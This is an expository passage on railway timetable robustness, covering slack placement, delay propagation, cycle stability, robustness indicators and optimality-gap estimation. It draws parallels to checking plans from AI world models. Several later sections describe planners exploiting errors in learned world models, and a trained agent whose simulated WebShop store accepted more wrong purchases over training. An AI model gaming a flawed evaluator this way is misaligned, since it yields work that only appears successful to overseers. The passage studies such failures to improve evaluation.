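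Even if a planner requires a fixed total amount of slack, an optimizer that minimizes travel time will put it where the fewest passengers are on board. Suppose a train makes ten trips, each from one station to the next, and one passenger travels between every pair of stations. The first and last trips carry 10 passengers each, and the two in the middle carry 30 each. A minute of slack adds 10 passenger-minutes of travel time at either end of the line and 30 in the middle, so the optimizer puts all the slack at the ends. Kroon and colleagues expect such a timetable to be unreliable.

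Planners often set slack by a rule of thumb. When Kroon and colleagues wrote their paper, Dutch planners added about 7% to the minimum running time. Swiss planners also added 7% for passenger trains, plus one minute for every half hour of running time and more at busy junctions. These rules spread slack roughly in proportion to running time. The alternative is to include disturbances in the model and have the optimizer put slack where it is most useful.

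### The delay equation

For a single train, Kroon and colleagues use this equation:

$$D_t = \max\{0,\; D_{t-1} + \delta_t - s_t\}.$$

Here $D_t$ is the delay at the end of trip $t$, $\delta_t$ is the new disturbance on that trip and $s_t$ is its supplement. The train starts with the delay from the previous trip, picks up the new disturbance and recovers as much as the supplement allows. The delay can't fall below zero, so unused supplement doesn't carry over to the next trip.

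Suppose a train makes three trips with three minutes of slack in total, and a door jams for three minutes on the first trip. With one minute of slack per trip, the delays are $0+3-1=2$, then $2+0-1=1$, then $1+0-1=0$. The next table compares this with other ways of placing the slack, and includes cases where the door jams on the second or third trip instead. Each cell lists the delays in minutes at the three stations.

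| Slack on trips 1, 2, 3 | Disturbance on trip 1 | Disturbance on trip 2 | Disturbance on trip 3 | Sum of all delays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 2, 1, 0 | 0, 2, 1 | 0, 0, 2 | 8 |
| 3, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 3, 3 | 0, 0, 3 | 9 |
| 0, 3, 0 | 3, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 3 | 6 |
| 0, 0, 3 | 3, 3, 0 | 0, 3, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 9 |

Slack on the first trip is the best protection against an early disturbance but useless against a later one. Slack on the last trip can absorb a disturbance from anywhere on the line, but only after passengers have arrived late at earlier stations. If the disturbance is equally likely on each trip, the best place for all three minutes is the middle trip. Slack there also adds the most to travel time if equal numbers of passengers travel between all pairs of stations.

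Where to put the slack depends on which delays count. If a railway measured delays only at the terminus, putting all the slack on the last trip would look perfect, because the train would always get there on time. Some countries do measure punctuality only at final destinations, according to *Stochastic Improvement of Cyclic Railway Timetables* (Kroon, Dekker and colleagues, 2006). The resulting delays at intermediate stations would come from a poor objective, since the model predicts them correctly.

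### Finding the best place for slack

Real disturbances vary in size and can occur on several trips of the same journey. Kroon and colleagues therefore draw $R$ random sets of disturbances, simulate the train's journey with each one, and choose the supplements that minimize the average delay:

$$\begin{aligned}
\min\ & \frac{1}{R}\sum_{r=1}^{R}\sum_{t=1}^{N} D_{t,r}\\
\text{s.t. } & D_{t,r} \ge D_{t-1,r} + \delta_{t,r} - s_t,\quad D_{t,r} \ge 0,\\
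& \sum_{t=1}^{N} s_t \le S,\quad s_t \ge 0.
\end{aligned}$$

This is a linear program even though the delay equation contains a maximum. The two inequalities for $D_{t,r}$ keep it at least as large as each term in the maximum, and minimization reduces it to the larger term. All $R$ journeys share the same supplements, because the planner has to fix the timetable before knowing what will go wrong.

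In their tests, disturbances averaged one minute per trip and followed an exponential distribution, in which small values are common and large ones rare. Total slack was also one minute per trip, and each optimization used 1,000 simulated journeys. The next table shows how much the optimized allocation reduced the average delay compared with spreading the same slack in proportion to running time.

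| Number of trips | Reduction in average delay |
|---|---|
| 2 | 1.2% |
| 5 | 9.5% |
| 10 | 16.3% |
| 15 | 20.1% |

The gain is larger on longer lines because a delay that the train recovers early no longer affects all the stations that follow. For two trips, the 2006 paper gives an exact solution. If disturbances average $m$ minutes, the best supplement on the first trip is

$$s_1^* = m\,\ln\!\left(\frac{1+\sqrt{1+4e^{S/m}}}{2}\right).$$

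With $m = 1$ and $S = 2$, this is 1.18 minutes, which leaves 0.82 for the second trip. The average delay falls 1.2%, from 0.503 to 0.497 minutes, which agrees with the simulation.

Placing slack carefully helps most when there is little of it. With ten trips, halving the slack raised the gain to 17.8%, and the optimizer moved the slack further towards the start of the line. Doubling the slack instead gave a gain of only 2.9%, and the best allocation was nearly even. However, the optimized timetable has little slack left at the end of the line, and average delays rise quickly there.

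### A Dutch corridor and the trial on the Zaanlijn

Kroon and colleagues then extended the model to all the passenger trains on a corridor from Haarlem, in the west of the Netherlands, to Maastricht and Heerlen in the south. They started from the 2004 timetable, which had supplements of about 7.9% on each trip, and set the average disturbance to the same percentage. The optimizer could move slack but not change the order of the trains. The next table shows the result for the line to Maastricht.

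| Trip | Average disturbance (minutes) | Optimized supplement (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| Haarlem to Amsterdam | 1.03 | 0.90 |
| Amsterdam to Duivendrecht | 0.81 | 1.16 |
| Duivendrecht to Utrecht | 1.25 | 1.96 |
| Utrecht to 's-Hertogenbosch | 2.05 | 2.51 |
| 's-Hertogenbosch to Eindhoven | 1.32 | 1.55 |
| Eindhoven to Roermond | 2.27 | 2.18 |
| Roermond to Sittard | 1.10 | 0.67 |
| Sittard to Maastricht | 1.10 | 0.00 |

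As in the example with three trips, slack shifts from the end of the line to the middle. The busy section between Amsterdam and Utrecht gets more slack than it would if no other trains used the line.

In the model, the average delay fell from 1.38 to 0.95 minutes, a reduction of 31%. The share of trains less than three minutes late, which is the Dutch definition of punctuality, rose from 83.7% to 89.5%. But the researchers measured these gains on the same 500 simulated cycles they had used to optimize the timetable, so the optimizer's curse could have inflated the results. They therefore tested both timetables on ten new sets of disturbances. The average delay fell from 1.34 to 0.92 minutes, still a reduction of 31%. With other probability distributions, the reduction ranged from 17%, when disturbances were rare but large, to 39%.

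These tests show that the optimizer did not just fit the timetable to one random sample, but they can't reveal errors in the model itself. The held-out data for the Wall task had the same limitation, because they contained the same wrong positions as the training data. The corridor model covers only southbound trains, leaves out freight, and assumes that trains from other lines enter the corridor on time.

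Kroon and colleagues report a trial of a later version of the model on the Zaanlijn, the line between Den Helder and Amsterdam. The line had been less punctual than the national average for years, so the operator ran an optimized timetable there for eight weeks in the summer of 2006. The total running time supplement and the stopping times stayed the same, and individual travel times hardly changed.

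| Period in 2006 | Punctuality on the Zaanlijn | Punctuality in the Netherlands |
|---|---|---|
| Weeks 1 to 13, old timetable | 79.4% | 86.5% |
| Weeks 22 to 29, optimized timetable | 85.4% | 84.8% |

The line went from 7.1 percentage points below the national figure to 0.6 above it. This is better evidence than any simulated gain, because the trains faced real disturbances. But the trial covered only one line for eight weeks, and the researchers warn that staff may have performed better because an experiment was under way.

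They also report that the new timetable helped with small disturbances but gave no clear advantage during large disruptions. The weekly figures don't clearly show this pattern. The Zaanlijn did better than the country as a whole in four of the eight weeks. Its biggest lead, 4.6 points, came in one of the three weeks with many major disruptions, though some of those disruptions may have been on other lines.

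For a larger area that includes the Zaanlijn, the same paper reports that simulated punctuality rose from 86.7% to 92.4% at the stations where the railway officially measures it. No running time changed by more than a minute. The researchers estimated the disturbances from the recorded movements of trains that no other train had held up. The trial did not test this forecast, because it used the 2006 timetable on a single line and the forecast was for the 2007 timetable across the larger area.

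### Headways and connections

On a shared network, a train can also be late because it has to wait for another one. Let $d_j$ be the delay of event $j$, $\delta_{ij}$ the disturbance to the activity from event $i$ to event $j$, and $s_{ij} = \pi_j - \pi_i - l_{ij}$ the slack in that activity. An event can happen only when every activity leading to it is complete. If no event happens ahead of schedule, this gives

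$$d_j = \max\Big\{0,\ \max_i\,\big(d_i + \delta_{ij} - s_{ij}\big)\Big\}.$$

This is the equation for a single train, except that the delay can now come from several sources. Depending on the activity, $s_{ij}$ is a supplement, a buffer or the passengers' spare time for changing trains. Delays from different sources do not add up, because the event only has to wait for the last activity to finish.

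Suppose trains follow one another on the same track with two-minute buffers, and the first is six minutes late. The trains behind it are four, two and zero minutes late, which adds up to six minutes of knock-on delay. With one-minute buffers, the next five trains are 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1 minutes late, for a total of 15. If the buffers stay at two minutes but the first train is 12 minutes late, the total is 30. Either change more than doubles the knock-on delay, because more trains are late and each is later. *Reliability of Railway Systems* (Vromans, 2005) describes this as a snowball effect that grows as a railway uses more of its capacity.

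Supplements and buffers can compete for the same time. *Railway Timetabling from an Operations Research Perspective* (Kroon, Huisman and Maróti, 2007) gives an example from the line between Amersfoort and Zwolle. An intercity takes 15 minutes to reach Harderwijk, a station on the way, and a stopping train takes 28. Each runs every half hour. The intercity can't overtake the stopping train on this section, and the trains have to stay three minutes apart.

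The stopping train must leave at least 3 minutes after one intercity. It must also reach Harderwijk at least 3 minutes before the next one passes, so it can leave no more than $30 + 15 - 3 - 28 = 14$ minutes after the first. That leaves the planner 11 minutes of buffer to divide between the two intercities. A 2-minute supplement for the stopping train would help it recover from its own delays but cut this buffer to 9 minutes. Adding slack to each train separately can therefore make the network worse.

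The simulations by Kroon and colleagues leave out dispatchers, so trains always keep their planned order and wait for every connection. In reality, a dispatcher may let a train leave without the passengers from a late one, a decision that railway researchers study as delay management. The 2006 paper gives a good reason for leaving out such decisions. The model draws all disturbances before it optimizes, so a simulated dispatcher would know in the morning that a door would jam in the afternoon. The model would then be a relaxation because it would allow decisions that require knowledge of the future, and the optimizer could choose a timetable that works only with those decisions.

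### Stability around a loop

Delays can also travel in a loop. A train that returns late to its starting point begins the next round late. Two trains that wait for each other's passengers can pass a delay back and forth. Whether the delay disappears depends on the total slack around the loop.

Suppose a train leaves A every hour, runs to B and comes back. If driving, stopping and turning round take at least 56 minutes, the train has four minutes of slack per cycle, so a 12-minute delay disappears after three cycles. If the round trip takes at least 60 minutes, the train is still 12 minutes late at the end of the day, even if nothing else goes wrong. A nominal model treats both timetables as feasible.

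Sparing and Goverde (2017), in *A cycle time optimization model for generating stable periodic railway timetables*, call a timetable stable if delayed trains return to their planned times without rescheduling. The test is to compute the minimum cycle time, which is the shortest interval at which the whole pattern could repeat. If $C$ is a loop of activities that takes up $k_C$ cycles of the timetable, the minimum cycle time is

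$$\lambda = \max_C \frac{\sum_{(i,j)\in C} l_{ij}}{k_C}.$$

The timetable is stable only if $\lambda$ is less than its actual cycle time $T$. The loop with the largest ratio is the critical circuit, where delays take longest to disappear. For instance, a loop with 118 minutes of work spread over two one-hour cycles has a ratio of 59 minutes. It has two minutes of slack per two-hour round, so a 12-minute delay lasts six rounds, or 12 hours.

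The calculation uses max-plus algebra, in which taking the maximum replaces addition and addition replaces multiplication. The equations for event times are linear in this algebra, so planners can compute $\lambda$ efficiently even for large networks. For a fixed order of trains, $\lambda$ depends only on the minimum times. Moving slack around a loop changes how late the train is at each station but not how many rounds it needs to recover.

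Changing the order of trains can change the critical circuit. Sparing and Goverde therefore let their optimizer choose the order of trains and the stations where they overtake, with the aim of making $\lambda$ as small as possible. The price of a large gap between $\lambda$ and $T$ is unused capacity. Their approach complements the model by Kroon and colleagues, which keeps the order fixed and decides where the slack goes. (Robust optimization, another family of methods, protects a timetable against a chosen set of disturbances.)

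A stable timetable can still run late most of the time, because the stability test considers a single delay with no further disturbances. If the train from A meets new disturbances in every cycle, its delay at the end of each cycle follows the equation for a single train, with a supplement of four minutes. Queueing theory uses the same equation for waiting times. For independent, exponentially distributed disturbances, it gives these long-run averages:

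| Average disturbance per cycle (minutes) | Average delay at the end of a cycle (minutes) |
|---|---|
| 2.0 | 0.5 |
| 3.0 | 3.6 |
| 3.8 | 35 |

When the average is four minutes or more, the delay has no long-run limit. The same loop can therefore run well for years and then get sharply worse when, for example, more passengers make every stop slightly longer.

### The Swiss timetable of December 2024

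CTSO and CFF's *Horaire CFF 2025* (2024), a joint statement by western Switzerland's seven cantons and the Swiss Federal Railways (SBB, or CFF in French), describes a similar development. According to the statement, planners had kept adding trains to a basic timetable that dated from the Rail 2000 reform, and growing passenger numbers had slowed boarding, until the timetable no longer had enough spare time for trains to run punctually. A new timetable, which took effect on 15 December 2024, lengthened long-distance running times by a few minutes to improve punctuality and allow for construction work.

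The next table shows SBB's punctuality figures from Swissinfo's *Swiss Federal Railways reports record punctuality in 2025* and *Swiss trains more punctual than ever in 2024*.

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| French-speaking Switzerland | 89.2% | 91.9% | 93.4% |
| All of Switzerland | 92.5% | 93.2% | 94.1% |
| Difference in percentage points | −3.3 | −1.3 | −0.7 |

Punctuality in the region rose by 1.5 points in 2025, which SBB attributes to the new timetable. National punctuality rose by 0.9 points that year, so the region gained only 0.6 points on the country as a whole. The region had improved more in 2024, by 2.7 points, almost entirely under the old timetable. SBB credited that gain to earlier timetable adjustments, but it was also measured from an unusually low starting point. The Local's *Where in Switzerland are the trains the least punctual?* (2024) reports that SBB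 blamed the 2023 result on construction sites.

The new timetable changed more than running times. More long-distance trains now stop at Renens, near Lausanne, so the fastest journey between Geneva and Lausanne takes 39 minutes instead of 35. Intercity trains from the foot of the Jura mountains now end at Lausanne because the line to Geneva was too busy to run them reliably. Several small stations lost their trains, partly to keep the schedule reliable, while other services became more frequent. An article posted by citrap-vaud (2024), a public transport association, quotes a forecast of 15% more trains in the region. Conditions outside the timetable also changed. The Swiss transport ministry, UVEK, reports that SBB overcame its shortages of drivers and trains in 2025, while passenger traffic grew. Buses also replaced trains between Bern and Fribourg for eight weeks that summer.

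Longer planned running times also raise punctuality because lateness is measured against the timetable. SBB counts a train as on time if it arrives less than three minutes late. A train that takes 38 minutes is late if the timetable allows 35 minutes and punctual if it allows 37, although passengers arrive no sooner. Slack may also have stopped delays from spreading in western Switzerland, but the annual percentages don't show how much each effect contributed. On the Zaanlijn, longer journey times can't explain the improvement, because the trial moved slack without adding any.

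## Checking a plan outside the model that produced it

The trial on the Zaanlijn tested an optimized timetable by running it for eight weeks. Planners usually want an answer earlier, and the quickest and cheapest checks use only the model that produced the plan, so they share that model's errors. More independent checks catch more errors but take more time and money, and real-world trials can do damage.

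### The model's own score

The planner has already computed one signal, the predicted score. In *Do Latent World Models Really Select the Right Actions?*, Zhang and Li (2026) tested how informative this score is about the plans left at the end of a search. They ran a cross-entropy planner with JEPA-WM on 144 episodes per task and executed every candidate from the final round. They tested two search sizes, a small one with 5 rounds of 64 candidates and a large one with 30 rounds of 300.

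| Task | Search | At least one final candidate succeeds | Top-scored candidate succeeds | Random final candidate succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointMaze | Small | 90% | 56% | 34% |
| PointMaze | Large | 92% | 76% | 77% |
| Push-T | Small | 26% | 18% | 2% |
| Push-T | Large | 69% | 67% | 67% |
| Wall | Small | 36% | 30% | 4% |
| Wall | Large | 84% | 74% | 72% |

The top-scored candidate does far better than a random one after the small search, but only about as well after the large search. By then the search has discarded almost every candidate that the score could distinguish from the winner, so the score can't also be used to check the winner. This problem doesn't show up in the usual success rate, which was 91% on the PointMaze episodes for the same planner with replanning.

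The large search still raised success on all three tasks, so these results are not evidence of exploitation. To find out where the score goes wrong, Zhang and Li rescored the small search's final candidates using the frame each one actually reached. On PointMaze, choosing by the predicted score had lost 61% as much as choosing at random, while choosing by the rescored values lost only 6% as much. On Push-T, where the agent pushes a T-shaped block, rescoring reduced the loss only from 58% to 53%. Wrong predictions therefore explain most of the loss on PointMaze, but on Push-T the distance to the goal image is itself a poor guide.

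### Distance from the training data

A model is more likely to be wrong about situations unlike its training data, so distance from that data can help predict when a plan will fail, depending on where the distance is measured. In *ATLAS*, Fang, Yao and Cheng (2026) used this distance to predict planning failures by LeWorldModel on Push-T. It predicted failure with an AUROC of 0.76 when measured in the encoder's intermediate features, but 0.44, slightly worse than chance, when measured in the final vector that the planner uses. The intermediate features contained information about how unfamiliar a situation was, but most of it was lost in the last step of compression.

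This score rates how unfamiliar a situation is. For individual plans, the novelty scores that Tian and colleagues tested were close to chance, because the search makes the predicted end state resemble the goal. An inequality shows how little room this leaves for a warning. Let $\hat z(a)$ be the predicted end state of plan $a$, $z_g$ the vector of the goal image, and $q$ any novelty score that changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance. Since the predicted cost $\hat c(a)$ is the squared distance to the goal,

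$$|q(\hat z(a)) - q(z_g)| \;\le\; L\,\|\hat z(a) - z_g\| \;=\; L\sqrt{\hat c(a)}.$$

The goal is an ordinary image with a normal novelty score. If the search cuts the predicted cost by a factor of 100, the largest possible gap between the end state's novelty score and the goal's shrinks to a tenth of what it was, whether or not the plan works.

The argument covers only the end state, and a plan may pass through unfamiliar states on the way. In *Bounding Distributional Shifts in World Modeling through Novelty Detection*, Jing and Boularias (2025) score every predicted state. They train an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it, on the same images as the world model. The autoencoder reconstructs unfamiliar states badly, so the planner adds the reconstruction error to the score it minimizes. In simulated tasks with a robot arm, this cut the average distance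 between the final and desired shapes from 9.2 to 5.4 for a cloth, from 1.39 to 1.01 for a rope, and from 0.39 to 0.36 for a pile of small particles.

The test covered only five scenes per task, and these figures come from the best of four weights for each task, so they are probably too favourable. But with the rope and the cloth, the planner did better with a novelty score than without one at all four weights. Jing and Boularias deliberately trained their world models on little data, recorded from random actions. Novelty scores are probably most useful in such cases, where many plans go clearly outside the training data.

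### Disagreement among several models

Another approach is to train several models on the same task, with different random starting points or samples of the data, and compare their predictions. The predictions should agree where data are plentiful but differ where data are scarce, because each model fills the gaps differently. Disagreement therefore estimates epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of knowledge rather than from chance in the environment.

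This works well in some settings. *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2021) compared several uncertainty measures on a simulated hopping robot and found that the variance across models tracked the true prediction error most closely. *All Models are Wrong, Knowing Where is Useful* (Frauenknecht, Subhasish and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that stops an imagined rollout when disagreement is too high or too much uncertainty has accumulated. With it, a one-wheeled robot learned to race after 11 minutes of real driving and clearly outperformed a conventional controller. The robot also kept collecting new data, so disagreement alone doesn't explain the result.

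These models predict measured quantities such as joint angles and speeds. Disagreement is less reliable for models that work with compressed images. In *Biased Dreams*, Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) studied the type of world model in Dreamer, a widely used reinforcement learning system. When a rollout started from an unfamiliar state, the predictions tended to drift back towards familiar ones. The models then agreed again, although the imagined future had little to do with the real one. If the familiar states also had high rewards, the model overestimated the return.

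In *Nothing to Disagree About*, Khan and Šiljak (2026) changed the physics of Push-T while the agent was acting. Three DINO-WM predictors forecast each step from the last three real frames. The table shows how each quantity differed from its value in an identical run without the change in physics.

| Change | Error in the block's predicted position | Disagreement before the step | Mismatch with the frame that followed |
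|---|---|---|---|
| Slippery floor | × 2.79 | × 0.77 | × 2.08 |
| Higher friction | × 1.45 | × 1.07 | × 1.30 |
| Sudden shove of the block | × 11.2 | × 1.00 | × 5.08 |

On the slippery floor, the error nearly tripled while disagreement fell by almost a quarter. A change in lighting, which doesn't affect the physics, raised disagreement by 13%, more than any physical change did. An alarm set to go off in 5% of normal runs went off in only 2% of runs on the slippery floor.

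The predictors disagree so little because they all ignore the block's past motion. When Khan and Šiljak replaced the past frames with copies of the current one, the predictions barely changed. All the training data had the same friction, so the current frame and the action were nearly enough to predict the next frame. Adding more predictors of this kind would not help, because they would also ignore the motion that reveals a slippery floor. The three predictors were trained for only about 5% as many steps as the released model, but that model ignored past motion too.

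On an unchanged floor, disagreement did indicate which single steps the models would predict badly, with a rank correlation of 0.56. The correlation was only 0.22 for predictions 15 steps ahead, and a planner relies on such multi-step predictions.

Errors in shared training data are also hard to detect by comparing models. If every model learns from the same wrong positions, as on Wall, the models can all make the same wrong prediction. Penalizing disagreement still raised success there, perhaps because the models' predictions differed for the unusually large actions in the adversarial plans. The mismatch in the last column of the table is more dependable because it uses a real observation, but it is available only after the agent has acted.

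### Indicators read off a timetable

A timetable lists its slack openly, so planners can assess it without running it or simulating disturbances. One common indicator is the weighted average distance (WAD), which shows whether the supplements lie near the start or the end of a line. If a train makes trips $0$ to $N$ with supplements $s_0, \dots, s_N$, Lusby and colleagues give it as

$$\text{WAD} = \frac{\sum_{i} i\, s_i}{N \sum_{i} s_i}.$$

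The WAD is 0 if all the slack is on the first trip and 1 if it is all on the last. It measures where the slack is, but not how well it reduces delays. In the previous section's example with three trips, putting one minute of slack on each trip and putting all three minutes on the middle trip both give a WAD of 0.5, but the delays added up to eight minutes in the first case and six in the second. On the Dutch corridor from Haarlem to Maastricht, optimization moved the WAD only from about 0.53 to 0.44, while the average simulated delay fell by 31%.

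Another indicator, the sum of shortest headway reciprocals (SSHR), adds up $1/h$ over all pairs of consecutive trains, where $h$ is their smallest gap on a section of track. Four trains an hour at 15-minute intervals give $4/15 \approx 0.27$. If the gaps alternate between 5 and 25 minutes, the sum is 0.48. A higher value means that delays pass more easily from one train to the next. According to Lusby and colleagues, its inventors tested it by simulation on one Dutch line, and delays fell when they made the trains' speeds more uniform, as expected from the indicator.

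Andersson and colleagues designed an indicator that also shows planners where to act. In *Quantifying railway timetable robustness in critical points* (2013), they identify critical points, where one train enters a line behind another or overtakes it. Their indicator, robustness in critical points (RCP), is the sum of the first train's slack before the point, the buffer time between the trains, and the second train's slack after the point. They applied it to the line between Malmö and Alvesta in southern Sweden.

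Suppose these amounts are 3, 2 and 1 minutes at one point, and 5, 1 and 0 at another, so both points have an RCP of 6. If the first train is held for three minutes right at the point, the second train runs one minute late in the first case and recovers. In the second case it runs two minutes late and has no slack to recover with. RCP also doesn't include how often trains are late at a given point.

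Evidence that such indicators predict delays is limited. The test of SSHR was a simulation, and Andersson and colleagues compared RCP with other indicators. Lusby and colleagues mention another group of indicators, based mostly on headways, that their author did not test on real data.

Indicators also inherit errors in the planned minimum times. Peterson (2012), in *Towards A Robust Traffic Timetable For The Swedish Southern Mainline*, analysed the recorded delays of two services and found that the timetable typically underestimated the time spent in stations. Trains lost time at stations and recovered part of it between them. If a stop takes a minute longer than planned every day, the delay uses up one minute of the next supplement, but an indicator still counts that minute as slack.

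### Fresh scenarios and the optimality gap

Simulating disturbances tests how all the slack in a timetable works together. Planners often simulate a sample of days, choose the timetable with the lowest average delay on that sample, and report this average. That figure is too low on average, even if the simulated days are perfectly realistic.

In an invented example, a door jams once a day, with equal probability on the first or the second of two trips, and the planner can protect only one trip. A jam causes no delay on the protected trip and four minutes of delay on the other, so the true average delay is two minutes whichever trip is protected. If the planner uses a sample of three days, all the jams fall on the same trip a quarter of the time, and it protects that trip and estimates a delay of zero. Otherwise the jams split two to one, and it protects the trip with two jams and estimates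 $4/3$ minutes. The average estimate is $\tfrac14 \cdot 0 + \tfrac34 \cdot \tfrac43 = 1$ minute, half the true delay.

| Days in the sample | Average reported delay (minutes) | True average delay (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00 | 2.00 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 5 | 1.25 | 2.00 |
| 100 | 1.84 | 2.00 |

This is the optimizer's curse again, except that the errors now come from the choice of days. Let $f(x)$ be the true expected cost of timetable $x$, $\hat f_N(x)$ its average cost over $N$ random days, and $\hat x$ the timetable that the planner wants to check. Then

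$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\min_x \hat f_N(x)\Big] \;\le\; \min_x f(x) \;\le\; f(\hat x).$$

The first inequality holds because, on any sample, the lowest average cost is no higher than the average cost of the truly best timetable. The second holds because no timetable beats the best one.

The bias is useful because it gives a lower limit for the best possible cost. *Fast Approaches to Improve the Robustness of a Railway Timetable* (Fischetti, Salvagnin and Zanette, 2007) uses this limit to judge timetables from the Italian railways. The method, sample average approximation, has three steps.

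1. Evaluate $\hat x$ on many fresh samples that played no part in choosing it. The average estimates $f(\hat x)$, which is an upper limit for the best possible cost.
2. For each of many samples, compute the best timetable for that sample and its cost. The average estimates the lower limit.
3. Subtract the lower estimate from the upper one. The result is the estimated optimality gap, the amount by which a better timetable might improve on $\hat x$.

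In the example with three-day samples, the upper estimate is 2 minutes and the lower is 1, so the estimated gap is 1 minute, although the two timetables are equally good. The estimate is cautious because, on average, it exceeds the true gap by the bias. With 100 days per sample, the estimated gap falls to 0.16 minutes.

Choosing scenarios well also reduces the error. Fischetti and colleagues use Latin hypercube sampling, which divides a probability distribution into equally likely slices and draws one value from each, so a sample can't consist mostly of good days by accident. In their tests, this cut the variance by a factor of ten or more.

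As on the Dutch corridor, fresh scenarios can't reveal an error common to all of them, such as missing freight trains.

### From operations research to robots

Muratore, Gienger and Peters (2019), in *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning*, applied the same method to robots. They train policies in physics simulators with randomly drawn masses, friction coefficients and delays, an approach called domain randomization. Each simulator plays the role of one day in the timetable example. Robots maximize a return instead of minimizing a cost, so the bias is upward. With $J(\theta)$ as the true expected return of policy $\theta$ over all simulators, and $\hat J_n(\theta)$ as its average over $n$ of them, the simulation optimization bias is

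$$b = \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_\theta \hat J_n(\theta)\Big] - \max_\theta J(\theta) \;\ge\; 0.$$

Muratore and colleagues credit earlier work in operations research with describing both the bias and the optimality gap. Their contribution is to use the gap to decide when to stop training.

1. Draw a set of random simulators and train a candidate policy on them.
2. Draw several new sets and train a reference policy on each, starting from the candidate.
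3. On each reference policy's own simulators, measure how much better it does than the candidate, with the same starting positions and sensor noise for both.
4. From these differences, compute an upper confidence limit for the candidate's average shortfall.
5. If the limit is below a chosen threshold, stop. Otherwise, repeat with more simulators.

The reference policies have an advantage because they trained on the simulators used for the comparison, which makes the estimate cautious, as in the timetable example. The method also needs a lot of simulated data. With ten reference policies, each trained on as much data as the candidate, only an eleventh of the data trains the policy that the robot will use. Because training may not find the best policy, a reference policy sometimes does worse than the candidate. The procedure then substitutes a better reference policy or counts the difference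 as zero.

The researchers tested their policies on two real machines. One tilts a plate to keep a ball in the centre, and the other moves a cart to keep a pole upright. A policy trained in a single simulator with the manufacturer's values failed in 38 of 40 trials with the ball and in all 10 with the pole, although it had solved both tasks in simulation. The policies trained on randomized simulators mostly succeeded.

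This is good evidence for randomization but weaker evidence for the stopping rule, because a rival method, EPOpt, also randomizes its simulators but doesn't estimate a gap, and its policies mostly succeeded too. The gap estimate also assumes that reality resembles one of the random simulators. All the policies lost more performance on the real cart than on the real plate, which the researchers attribute to effects missing from the simulator, such as a worn plastic gear. Randomizing parameters can't represent an effect that has no parameter. The choice of ranges therefore matters a lot, but researchers rarely discuss it, according to the review *Robot Learning from Randomized Simulations* (2021).

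The mathematics carried over to robots because it requires only a way to draw independent scenarios and a score for each, and random simulators provide both. A fixed world model provides only one scenario, and drawing new starting positions does not change its errors.

### Independent simulators and trials in reality

A second simulator can reveal errors in the first if it makes different simplifications, as microscopic simulation does for macroscopic timetables. But two models can omit the same thing. Even a perfect simulation of tracks and signals would not have revealed GTR's shortage of drivers in 2018.

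Checking a plan independently is expensive. Frauenknecht and colleagues point out that building a simulator that is both fast and accurate takes a great deal of engineering, and may be impossible where a robot's movements depend on complicated physical contact. Trials on real robots take time and expert staff, wear out equipment and can damage the machine. On a railway, trials can also disrupt passengers' journeys.

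Small trials also leave much uncertainty. If a plan fails with probability $p$, it passes $n$ independent trials in a row with probability $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the highest failure rate that is still compatible with $n$ successes at 95% confidence:

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}.$$

For 10 trials this is 26%, for 50 it is 6%, and for 300 it is 1%. In the test by Tian and colleagues, DINO-WM lost none of the 50 PointMaze problems it had solved, so its true adversarial rate there could still be as high as 6%. The formula assumes independent trials. Railway days that share weather or construction sites are not independent, so eight weeks of service count as fewer than 56 trials.

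A failed trial does not show whether the model or the search was at fault. *Measuring the Planner in Latent World Model Evaluation* (2026) defines model error as the lowest failure rate that any planner could achieve with a given model, cost function and computing budget. Any further failures are search error. On Wall with JEPA-WM, one of Tian and colleagues' planners failed on 44% of the problems and another on 29%, so at least 15 of the 44 percentage points are search error. Failures from plans that exploit the model also count as search error if another planner could have avoided them.

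A test with one planner therefore doesn't validate a world model for other planners. The simulated WebShop store accepted more and more wrong purchases as the agent trained, although the simulator did not change. Developers who use a world model as a test environment have to compare it with reality again whenever the policies under test improve. *VIScore* (2026) proposes a measure of the errors in a world model that a planner can exploit. It also warns that results from a single random seed can be badly misleading, and argues that unfamiliar situations should be mandatory in such tests because current benchmarks use the same environment as the training data.

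### When the test becomes a target

A test loses its independence when developers use it to choose between plans. Suppose ten versions of a planner all have a true success rate of 70%, and each attempts 50 test problems. The measured rates vary with a standard deviation of about $\sqrt{0.7 \times 0.3 / 50} \approx 6.5$ percentage points. If the errors are independent, the best of ten is overrated by 1.54 standard deviations on average, so the winner appears to solve 80%. (Using the same problems for all ten versions makes the errors similar and reduces the effect.)

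The TwoRoom results of Tian and colleagues include a small example of this. The success rate was 0.80 when they used the test problems themselves to choose the best round for stopping the search. It fell to 0.77, no better than running the search to the end, when they used separate problems to choose the round.

Timetable indicators have the same weakness. A high RCP is a sign of well-placed slack if the timetable was planned without using RCP. An optimizer that maximizes RCP will also find timetables that raise it without reducing delays, for example by adding slack where trains are rarely late. After optimizing timetables for RCP, Solinen (2017) therefore assessed them by microscopic simulation.

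But if planners revise a timetable until it passes the microscopic simulation, they are in effect searching for one that satisfies both the planning model and the simulation. The timetable that passes may still depend on something both models leave out, such as the number of drivers who know the route.

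## Safety margins in timetables and penalties for model uncertainty

Besides checking for bad plans after the search, railway planners and AI researchers can build caution into the search itself. Railway planners add margins so that a timetable still works when trains run late, and AI researchers lower the scores of plans whose outcomes are uncertain under the model. Both give up some predicted performance for this protection and have to decide how much.

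### Strict robustness

A timetable is strictly robust if it stays feasible in every case that the planner wants to guard against. Let $d_{ij}$ be the disturbance to the activity from event $i$ to event $j$, $\Delta_{ij}$ its largest possible value, and $U$ the set of all combinations of disturbances under consideration. The timetabling problem of Goerigk and Schöbel then becomes

$$\min \sum_{(i,j)} w_{ij}(\pi_j-\pi_i) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \pi_j-\pi_i \ge l_{ij}+d_{ij} \ \text{ for every activity and every } d\in U.$$

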